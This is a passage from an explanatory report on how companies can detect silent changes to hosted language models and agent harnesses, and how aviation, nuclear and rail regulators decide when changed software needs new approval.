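Suppose two old answers match in 30 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match in 30, and an old and a new answer match in 24. Then $D = 30 + 30 - 48 = 12$, whereas an unchanged model would give a value near zero. To check whether 12 could be due to chance, the user shuffles the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculates $D$ each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 12 or more, the result counts as a detected change.

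In simulations, the method detected alterations such as quantisation with a median probability of 77.4%, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those produced with the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

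A difference can appear even when the host has not swapped the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found large distances even between copies of the same model, apparently because hosts run different serving software. This is less of a problem for a company that compares an API's current answers with its past ones, since new serving software also changes the agent's configuration.

Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each of the leading candidates. These numbers vary slightly between identical requests, so the test compares their averages over time. It can detect a single step of additional training, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the earlier two-sample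 test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints (each a model as offered by one host) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected models with openly available weights. They asked several hosts about earlier suspected changes, and none confirmed one, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

Researchers found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the rule of three, this gives an upper limit of about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, or one every 28 months. This limit is too low if one change tends to affect many endpoints at once, and the strict threshold for detecting changes would have missed small ones.

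Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore devised a test that needs only the text of the answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the first word of the reply. If the model gives the two tokens scores $z_A$ and $z_B$, it chooses A with probability

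$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. A tie gives 50%. If an update moves the scores apart by just 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so a prompt that used to produce two different answers now produces one.

Daily tests of 53 inexpensive endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes on eight. One change matched an entry in the public changelog of the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The test is becoming less widely usable, however, because it needs a very low temperature and Anthropic's newest API version rejects any temperature setting.

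A test this sensitive will also detect changes that make no difference to invoices. When it detects a change, the company has reason to run the slower accuracy tests and a date from which to count results separately.

### When only some requests change

All these tests have trouble detecting a change that affects only a small share of requests. In early August 2025, when Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a daily check of 15 independent requests would have had about an 11% chance each day of reaching a wrong server at least once.

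*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses a deliberate version of this problem, in which a host saves money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Honest hosts also differ in their settings, but a different setting usually shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that look out of place. The method runs its own copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that copy would be to produce each of the host's answers. It then adjusts for any shift across the whole batch and counts the answers that are still highly unusual.

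With 200 requests, *API-TAIL*'s method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Two older methods, including an adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test, caught none of the substitutions they were tested on once the researchers allowed for honest differences between hosts. The researchers mixed in the substitute answers themselves, so the results don't show how often hosts cheat. *API-TAIL*'s method failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served by its developer.

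The method requires the model's weights, which companies that use Claude or GPT models through an API don't have. They can only compare the API's current answers with its earlier ones, provided they saved enough of those before the change.

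## Which changes to an agent invalidate its record?

When a company's engineers or the vendor of its harness change an agent, somebody knows about it, which is often not true when a hosted model changes silently. Deciding whether the change matters is harder. Adding one line to a system prompt can lower an agent's quality, and replacing the entire harness sometimes makes no measurable difference.

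### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, whose weights had stayed the same.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the interface appeared frozen. In tests, medium effort had produced slightly lower quality but much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, though most left the setting at its new default. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April.

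On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to make old sessions cheaper to resume by deleting Claude's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation as a record of why Claude made each edit. Because of a bug, the software deleted reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude went on working with less and less information about why it had chosen its approach. It forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

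On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, and added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without finding a regression. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

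The company's checks failed in different ways. Its tests had detected the downside of lower effort, but it misjudged how much users would mind. The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and internal use, because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An experiment running only inside Anthropic made the bug harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to the display of reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The length limit passed the original evaluations because they were too narrow.

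The changes also affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic has since promised to run broad evaluations for every system prompt change, release risky changes gradually, and use the public version more widely inside the company.

### One model in several harnesses

The best-controlled comparison suggests that changing the model affects an agent's results more than changing the harness, at least for success on coding tasks. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, rerunning the same agent changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. Ben Kus of Box expects the opposite pattern. He told Marshall that companies will probably see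 the most severe differences in results from the choice of harness, and smaller differences among the leading models.

A particular model can still perform poorly in a particular harness. On a larger set of 445 mostly easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode did not continue responses that had reached a length limit. On the hard tasks, another model scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in one of the other harnesses.

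These differences are mostly smaller than the harness effects that Gertler and colleagues reported. How well the researchers connected each harness to the test may partly explain the gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

Marshall uses Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that passed 63.3% of its tasks, to illustrate how harnesses affect cost. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran Kimi K3 in 12 configurations of nine harnesses. Two configurations had that same pass rate, one at a median cost of $3.28 per task and the other at $18.34.

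Runta's pass rates ranged from 50.0% to 66.7%, but with 30 trials per configuration, the best and worst were only five successes apart. Liu and Han calculate that even a comparison with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. Codex came first in Runta's ranking but last of eight in Composio's *8 Best AI Agent Harnesses in 2026*, which tested the same model on 25 other tasks. Runta's design therefore doesn't support a claim about which harness is more reliable. The research centre imec found a range of only 44% to 52% for two models in three harnesses.

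The evidence on token use is stronger. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. They also found that harnesses with similar pass rates failed differently. OpenHands submitted plausible but wrong solutions in 14 of 100 trials, while the other two harnesses never did. An invoice agent that stops when it is stuck is much safer than one that prepares a wrong payment, even if both complete the same share of invoices.

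New releases of the same harness can also change an agent's performance. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of the coding harness Qwen Code with a fixed model, running each release twice on 50 tasks. The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39%, with no clear trend. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points for each release. The best and worst releases were at least three standard errors from the average, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the range. Every regression traced to specific code had passed the project's automated tests, none of which ran the agent on sample coding tasks.

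Liu and Han's results are fairly reassuring for a company that uses a coding agent and reviews its work. They are much less reassuring for the invoice company, because their tightest limit on the average difference between two harnesses is about 2 percentage points, 20 times the failure rate of 1 in 1,000 that the clerk's record supports.

### What each part can change

**Fine-tuning** trains a model further on a company's own examples and can change every weight. It can also make the model more dependent on its harness. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study in which models fine-tuned on one harness's transcripts lost up to 29 points when run in another, while the original models varied far less.

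Quantization can change how an agent works while leaving its score intact. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the precision of several models from 16 to 4 bits and tested them on simulated customer service. On telecom tasks, Gemma-4-31B's score fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it didn't have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agent could usually recover. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the gap between the versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. An invoice agent would have the same problem if its bank interface locked after two errors. But only two of the ten combinations of model and task type showed a significant rise in errors, and reducing precision to 8 bits did almost no harm.

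Quantization can also make an agent depend more on its tools. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small Qwen coding model solved 27 problems at full precision, 17 of them without running any code. One 4-bit version solved 25, all after running code. The effect of quantization can depend on the prompt too. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (2026), the 8-bit version of one model recovered from tool failures up to 35 points more often than the 4-bit version with some prompts, and up to 50 points less often with others.

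The effect of changing **reasoning effort** is less certain. When Liu and Han switched off thinking in a Qwen model, its score fell 11 points in one harness and rose 2 to 3 points in the other two. Even the 11-point drop is only five of the 45 tasks, so it may be partly due to chance.

**System prompts and other instructions** can have different effects in different harnesses. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills*, Vo, Doshi and Sheinin (2026) studied "skills", which are written instructions for a particular job. One skill told an agent how to divide a company's revenue among nine software applications. They compared the full instructions with a shorter version, using up to 104 checks on the agent's results and steps. With GPT-5.6-Sol, the shorter version lowered the pass rate by 12.9 percentage points in Codex and raised it by 1.2 points in Claude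 Code.

The final revenue figures were correct in all 120 trials of this skill, so a record that checked only those figures would have shown no failures. The deviations were in other steps; for instance, some agents did not read stored data back before calculating. Some deviations may be harmless, because the checks include the designers' preferences about how to do the job.

Vo and colleagues ran only ten trials per combination. The shorter version also left out some requirements, so length alone may not be responsible. Across the study, unrecovered errors were much more common in Codex, but 18 of the 20 Codex runs behind the 12.9-point drop had none. The design supports the claim that one revision can help in one harness and hurt in another, but not that either harness is better.

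**Context handling** can matter a great deal when a model has a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested a coding agent under this condition and changed its harness to shorten old tool results and respond when work stalled. With the same model, the agent completely solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43. Stored memory carries a different risk, which none of these experiments measured. If the invoice agent saves the wrong bank account for a supplier, it may repeat the error on every invoice from that supplier.

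**Tools** can sometimes change with little effect on how many tasks an agent solves. Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the command shell from Claude Code, and the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of 45, changed by at most one, presumably because it could do the same work in other ways. In the Qwen Code study, one release rewrote the search tools and changed how the model received tool results. The agent still solved 26% of tasks but used 52% more tokens. Neither result isolates the effect of a tool's description, from which the model learns what the tool does. A new tool can also make new failures possible, such as releasing a payment twice.

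**Model routing** sends some requests to a different model. The closest measurement is Liu and Han's finding that a model swap changes twice as many outcomes as a rerun. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, users objected that Claude Code passed work to the smaller Haiku model more often than they expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. One user warned that in automated work a drop in quality can go unnoticed until three tasks later. Marshall reports that customers of the routing company Tetrate try automatic routing with one team first, then make it the default only if answers are as good as before and costs have fallen.

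**Changes to permissions** may affect only the consequences of an agent's decisions, as when the invoice company removes the clerk's approval. The closest evidence comes from Ben Sghaier and colleagues, who linked fixes to the harness's security code with lower token use and found no regressions from them. That code restricts what an agent can do, so the finding is weak evidence about the safety of giving an agent more freedom.

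A change in **the mix of tasks** can also invalidate a record, as in the earlier example of invoices in foreign currencies. In Liu and Han's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code failed about 5% of ordinary tasks and 19% of the hardest ones.

### If every change reset the record

If any of these parts can matter, the cautious rule is to start a new count after every change, but an agent that changes often would then never build a long record. Suppose the invoice company changes something once a week and processes about 250 invoices between changes. The rule of three would never put the upper limit on its error rate below 1.2%, even after years without an error. Some harnesses change much faster. The five that Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, and most coding agents either update themselves or prompt their users to update.

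The objection is a good one when the change is trivial, but needing a long record doesn't show that the old one applies to a changed agent. If the company kept the same harness version and released its own changes once a quarter, it would process about 3,250 invoices between resets, enough to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 just before each release. But it would wait up to three months for ordinary improvements, and it couldn't safely delay an urgent security fix. A more practical rule would reset the record only after a material change, one that could affect the agent enough to require new evidence.

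### What makes a change material?

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it invalidates an agent's record. Two of the harmful changes to Claude Code were a different default setting and one line of text. In the Qwen Code study, the number of lines changed in a release had almost no correlation (0.04) with the change in the share of tasks solved. Large changes can also be harmless. When Liu and Han replaced Claude Code with a release from a year earlier, Opus 5's result on the 45 hard tasks changed by at most one task.

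Which part of the agent changed is more informative. All three changes to Claude Code affected the model's input or how long it reasoned, so a rule covering those parts would have flagged them. The rule would have to be based on a change's effect on the model's input rather than its purpose, because the engineers behind the caching change meant only to save time and money. Ben Sghaier and colleagues also found that changes to the code that communicates with the model were associated with lower success, though the result was barely significant. But a rule this broad would flag a large share of harness releases, so a flag makes more sense as a reason to test the agent than to discard its record.

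Testing the agent before and after a change seems the most direct approach, but tests can miss problems, as weeks of them did with the length limit. Liu and Han's set of 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points four times out of five. By the same arithmetic, detecting a 3-point drop equally often would take roughly 1,200 tasks. A company should also rerun the old version for comparison, count tool errors as well as results, and include unusual conditions such as resumed sessions.

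The harm an agent could do determines how large an undetected change in its behaviour the company can accept, though it doesn't predict whether the behaviour will change. A programmer who reviews an agent's code may be able to tolerate a 3% drop in quality, but the invoice company couldn't accept a 3% error rate in payments that no clerk checks. Considering harm also means looking at changes to the agent's permissions, which a test of behaviour could miss entirely.

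These criteria are most useful together, and regulated industries combine some of them in formal classes of change. The company can use the part changed to decide whether to test the agent, and the possible harm to decide how thoroughly. For example, after correcting a typing error in the prompt, it could run 300 past invoices through both versions. If every payment matched, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 1% for the share of invoices on which the versions differ. To keep the limit of 1 in 1,000, the company would still have to judge that the correction was harmless.

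In the table below, "measured" means that an experiment, usually on coding or customer-service tasks, supports the likely effect. How far the old record applies is a judgement in every row.

| Change | Likely effect | How far the old record applies | Basis for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Any behaviour may change, and the model may depend more on its harness | Hardly at all; treat it as a new model | Measured for moves between harnesses, otherwise judgement |
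| Quantization to 8 bits | Little change in scores or tool errors | Mostly, after a short test | Measured |
| Quantization to 4 bits | Similar scores, sometimes twice the rate of tool errors | Weakly where failed calls are costly | Measured |
| Lower reasoning effort | From no loss to about 11 points, depending on the harness | Better for routine tasks than hard ones | Measured, on few tasks |
| System prompt or instructions | From no loss to about 13 points on checks of results and steps | Uncertain until tested, even after a one-line edit | Measured |
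| Context handling | Large when the model has little room or loses its earlier reasoning | Mainly to short tasks | Measured |
| Stored memory | One error may recur across many tasks | To tasks that don't use the changed notes | Judgement |
| Existing tools | Often more effect on cost than on success | Mostly, after a test of tasks that use them | Measured |
| Tool descriptions | The agent may choose the wrong tool | To tasks that don't need the tool | Judgement |
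| New tool | New kinds of failure | Not to tasks that use it | Judgement |
| Model routing | Like a new model for the rerouted requests | Only to requests that still reach the old model | Judgement, from measured model swaps |
| Wider permissions | Same decisions, worse consequences | To the failure rate but not to the harm | Judgement |
| Different mix of tasks | Failure rate moves towards that of the commoner tasks | To each type of task separately | Measured |
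| New harness | Usually small for success, sometimes large for cost or one model | Weakly until tested with the same model | Measured |

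## How do aviation, nuclear power and rail decide when changed software needs new approval?

All three industries compare the changed system with an approved version, work out what the change could affect, and repeat the safety checks on those parts. The central step is a change impact analysis, a documented study of which functions, requirements and tests the change affects. The company making the change usually does this work itself. It needs outside agreement before going ahead mainly when the change could make a serious accident more likely or worse, or when it undermines the reasoning behind the original approval.

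Take one small software change that all three industries could make. A control program reads a sensor many times a second and acts on the latest value. The readings are noisy, so an engineer rewrites a few lines to make the program act on the average of the past second instead. The average is steadier, but it lags. If the true value changes at a steady rate $r$, an average over a period $T$ is out of date by

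$$\frac{rT}{2}$$

A water level falling by 1 centimetre a second would read half a centimetre too high. Whether that error matters depends on how the program uses the reading, and nobody can tell that from the edited lines alone.

### Minor and major changes to aircraft

An aircraft design needs a type certificate, which covers the design as a whole. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants it. The FAA's rules, in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, divide design changes into two classes. A minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major.

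The FAA makes the certificate holder responsible for correctly classifying a change as minor or major. Certain manufacturers can approve minor changes themselves, using a method the FAA accepts, before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the manufacturer has to supply data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the regulations, and certify in writing that it has done so.

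A separate provision, the changed product rule, determines which edition of the safety regulations applies. The FAA adopted it in 2000, when manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and changing approved ones more often. According to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), small approved changes had added up to large differences from the original product. Without such a rule, a manufacturer could keep meeting only decades-old standards by never applying for a new certificate.

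Under the changed product rule, a change and the areas it affects must normally meet the regulations in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer may use older regulations if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, that it doesn't affect the area in question, or that the newer regulation would add little to safety or be impractical. A change is automatically significant if it doesn't retain the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA must also consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones, which makes it harder to avoid the newer regulations by splitting a large change into small ones. If a change is extensive enough, the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the manufacturer to apply for a new certificate.

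### Which software tests to repeat

The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, accept DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. The work it requires depends on the worst effect a software failure could have. Software has to meet 71 objectives if its failure could be catastrophic, but only 26 if the effects would be minor. Developers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

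When developers modify approved software, they use these links to identify which tests to repeat. FAA guidance from 2003 listed other things to examine, including timing and memory margins, data flow, inputs and outputs, development tools, and partitioning (the separation that stops one program from interfering with another).

Suppose the averaging change affects the height reading in an automatic landing system. If the aircraft is descending at 3 metres a second, the reading would be 1.5 metres too high, so the system would begin to raise the nose half a second late. The engineers would trace every function that uses the height, such as the throttle control and the spoken altitude calls, and repeat the tests for each. The change is probably major because it alters how the aircraft lands. Changing the same few lines in a cabin temperature display would almost certainly be minor.

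DO-178C also counts a move to a different aircraft as a change, even if the code stays the same. If a failure would be more serious on the new aircraft, the developer must bring the software up to the higher level. Ariane 5's guidance software had moved to a new vehicle in the same way. Developers may offer service history as evidence, but they have to show that the earlier use was relevant and that they knew which version was running throughout. IEC 61508 sets similar conditions.

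### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as a change to the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. The new model's engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

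MCAS originally worked only in extreme high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds. There, it no longer needed high acceleration as a second trigger and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It relied on one angle sensor at a time, and it could act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

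The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this expansion. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training said they did not. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", partly because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds.

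Pilots of the previous 737 could qualify for the MAX through differences training, which covers only what is new. This was a short computer course with no simulator session, and it left out MCAS. In March 2016, Boeing had also asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. Faulty readings from one sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

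The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, reported in October 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents submitted to the FAA. The panel recommended rewriting the changed product rule so that regulators would assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, instead of starting from the list of altered parts.

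It is debatable how much the changed product rule was to blame. A new type certificate would have required a broader review and compliance with modern rules for cockpit alerts, from which the MAX had an exception. But Boeing could have made the same assumption about pilots' reactions when applying for approval of a new aircraft. The more direct failure was that Boeing changed the function after engineers had analysed it, and people who relied on the analysis didn't know. The invoice company would make a similar mistake if it removed the clerk's approval without a new assessment.

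Before the MAX flew passengers again, the FAA required MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once per event and leave the pilots enough control to override it. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and report changes to it during development. According to the FAA, this information includes a safety assessment of systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

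The Act also required the FAA to re-examine how it approves changes to existing types, but the changed product rule remains almost the same. In August 2026 it still required manufacturers to show compliance for "the change and areas affected by the change". Its only amendment since the crashes came in 2024 and dealt with fuel efficiency.

### Eight questions for a nuclear plant

An American nuclear plant has a safety analysis report, which describes its equipment and procedures and analyses possible accidents. The plant's operator keeps this report up to date, and it serves as the baseline for judging changes. Under the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known by its section number as 50.59, the operator must obtain a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before making a change that would do any of the following:

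1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
2. make a malfunction of equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse
5. create the possibility of a different type of accident
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
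7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
8. depart from an analysis method on which the plant's safety case relies

An amendment is also necessary if the change affects the technical specifications, which are the operating limits written into the licence. Otherwise the operator can go ahead, but it must record why each answer is no and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The answers only determine who must review a change, so the plant's engineers have to establish beforehand whether it is safe.

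Suppose a nuclear plant wants to average the water level readings in its feedwater system, which supplies water to the steam generators. *Supplemental Guidance for Application of 10 CFR 50.59 to Digital Modifications* (2020), from the industry's Nuclear Energy Institute, names replacing instantaneous readings with time-averaged ones as a possible cause of harm. The operator would first screen the change by asking whether it could adversely affect a function described in the safety report. If so, the operator would go through the rule's eight questions. If averaging delayed the reading by half a second but the water level stayed within the range already analysed, the answers could all be no. If the analysis in the safety report depended on a pump reacting sooner than the delay would allow, the plant would probably need a licence amendment.

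The eight questions have a weakness that matters for systems that change often. After each change the operator updates the safety report, and the next change is measured against the updated version. Unlike the aviation rule, the questions don't cover the total effect of earlier small increases. If a plant treated a 5% rise in the frequency of some malfunction as minimal, ten such changes would raise it by 63%. The NRC could notice the drift from the reports it receives. A company that compares each version of its agent only with the previous one has no such check. It could avoid the drift by also testing each version against a fixed older one.

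The operator must also be careful about changing its measuring method along with its equipment. In the background to a 2026 proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes its staff's 1997 view that a plant can't justify a change by comparing results from two different methods, and has to use one valid method to analyse the plant both before and after. Engineers who replace an agent's model and test set in the same week likewise need to compare the old and new models on one valid test set.

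### When backups share software

Safety systems often have redundant channels, two or more sets of equipment that can each do the job. Redundancy helps only if the channels don't fail together. Suppose each of two controllers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. If a tenth of the failures come from a software fault that both share, they fail together about once in 10,000:

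$$0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0001$$

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is the main reason digital upgrades get special treatment. In NEI's example, a plant has two feedwater pumps, each with its own analog controller, and replaces both controllers with digital ones that run exactly the same software. This counts as an adverse effect even if each new controller is more reliable than the old one, because one software fault could now stop both pumps. The plant must then answer the eight questions, though it may still not need an amendment. If the two controllers ran different software, the guidance would not treat the change as adverse for this reason.

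Replacing one digital device with another also requires analysis. NEI warns that the new device may have different behaviour, response times and ways of failing, so engineers can't assume the two are equivalent. But a digital replacement isn't automatically adverse. A simple transmitter that converts one input into one output can pass the first screen if it has been comprehensively tested and has a long record in similar use.

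For more complex equipment, the NRC's *Clarification on Endorsement of Nuclear Energy Institute Guidance in Designing Digital Upgrades* (2018) lets plants argue that a common-cause failure is unlikely enough to leave out of the evaluation. The failure must be much less likely than the single failures already in the safety report, and comparable in likelihood to other shared failures the report leaves out, such as calibration errors. Plants must always support the argument with the design and the quality of the development process. They can also use operating experience to make up for some weakness in these, but only if the earlier equipment had a substantially similar architecture and worked under substantially similar conditions.

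This judgement is qualitative and sets no numerical failure rate, which makes it practical but leaves room for disagreement. The NRC issued the clarification partly because its inspectors had found that plants documented such judgements inconsistently. The clarification does not extend the approach to replacing the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59* (2021) accepts NEI's approach with some clarifications. One concerns the sixth question, about malfunctions with a different result. The plant needs an amendment if the change invalidates a basic assumption of the earlier analysis, for instance that a single fault will disable only one channel. It also needs one if the new results no longer meet the acceptance criteria in its safety report, and it can't substitute criteria from elsewhere.

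The invoice company would face the same problem if it replaced the clerk with a second agent that checks the first one's payments. If both agents used the same model, a supplier's misleading invoice might cause both to make a mistake, and multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance that both fail.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the rule. Plant operators could answer the first two questions by calculating how much a change would alter the yearly frequency of reactor core damage and of large early releases of radioactivity, as long as they preserved safety margins and layers of protection. They could also change some analysis methods without prior review of each change if the NRC had approved their process for validating such methods.

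The proposal was still pending in the autumn. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had told reporters that commissioners would review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that in late October the NRC completed a different rule, its first major change to reactor regulations under the 2025 executive order that also led to the proposal. Basing decisions on calculated risk would make them more consistent, but for software the result depends heavily on the failure rate that engineers enter into the calculation, which is often the number they know least about.

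### Six criteria for a railway

European Union railways follow Regulation (EU) 402/2013. The organisation proposing a change, such as a train operator or infrastructure manager, first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the proposer uses six criteria to judge whether the change is significant.

Suppose the averaging change affects the speed reading in a system that brakes a train when it goes too fast. If the train is accelerating at 0.5 metres per second squared, the reading will be 0.25 metres per second (about 0.9 kilometres per hour) too low. The system will react half a second late, and a train at 160 kilometres per hour covers about 22 metres in that time.

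| Criterion | What the proposer considers | The averaging change |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, allowing for safeguards outside the system | Possibly a derailment |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the industry or to the organisation | Low, since averaging is common |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | Low |
| Monitoring | Whether the organisation can watch the change in use and intervene | Easy if trains record both values |
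| Reversibility | Whether it can return to the old system | Easy if the old version is still available |
| Additionality | Recent safety-related changes that it judged not significant | Depends on the system's history |

The regulation doesn't set scores or weights for the criteria. A proposer could call this change significant because late braking might derail a train, or insignificant because the edit is simple, observable and easy to undo. If the proposer chooses "insignificant", it must keep a record of its reasons. If it chooses "significant", it must identify the hazards and show that the risks are acceptable, and an independent assessment body must check its work.

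The proposer can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, by estimating the risk explicitly, or by comparing the system with a similar one. The comparison system must have proved acceptably safe in use, must still qualify for approval today, and must have similar functions, interfaces and operating conditions.

The software must also satisfy its own standard, EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and covers both the development and maintenance of railway software. Developers must analyse the impact of each change, return to the earliest stage of development it affects, and repeat the later stages from there. For the averaging change, they might return to the requirement for how quickly the system must detect excess speed, then revise the design, code and tests that depend on it. They must take the same care as in the original development, even if the change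 counted as insignificant under the regulation.

### "Globally at least equivalent"

A 2017 French decree requires new or modified metros, trams and other guided public transport systems to be designed, built and run so that their overall level of safety is at least equivalent to the existing level, or to that of comparable systems. Engineers call this principle GAME, from *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent").

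The word "globally" allows trade-offs. Averaging the speed reading would slightly delay braking when a train really was too fast, but it might also prevent needless emergency stops, in which standing passengers can fall. The French principle permits this if passengers, staff and other people are at least as safe overall. The NRC's guidance is stricter. It allows plants to weigh good and bad effects together only if the effects depend on each other, as these two do because both come from the averaging. Under that rule, a rail operator couldn't use an unrelated improvement, such as better doors, to offset later braking.

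Suppose a new invoice agent makes fewer errors overall but starts paying one supplier twice. It could pass a global comparison despite these negative flips, but it would fail a rule that required every function to be at least as good as before. The global comparison is easier to satisfy and arguably more sensible, since hardly any replacement is better at everything, but someone has to weigh different harms on one scale. The decree also leaves open the statistical problem of how many failure-free journeys would show equivalence.

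### One edit in three industries

The averaging change shows how differently the three schemes divide the decision between the company and an outside reviewer.

| | Aircraft | Nuclear plant | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change | The manufacturer | The plant's operator | The organisation proposing it |
| Main test | Any appreciable effect on airworthiness? | Yes to any of eight questions? | Significant under six criteria? |
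| If the answer is no | The manufacturer may approve it by an accepted method | The operator makes the change, keeps a written evaluation and reports it later | The proposer records its reasons |
| If the answer is yes | The manufacturer shows the FAA that the change complies | The operator obtains a licence amendment first | An independent body checks the risk assessment |
| Likely result | Major, because it delays part of the landing | No amendment if the lag stays within the existing analysis | Open to argument, because the edit is simple but a failure could be severe |

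All three schemes let the company classify a change first, which is probably unavoidable given the number of changes. This is also each scheme's main weakness, because a company that misunderstands a change or wants to avoid delay can put it in the wrong class. Inspectors can use the written record to find the mistake later, but in the case of the 737 MAX, it was found only after the crashes.

### Tracing a change through a neural network

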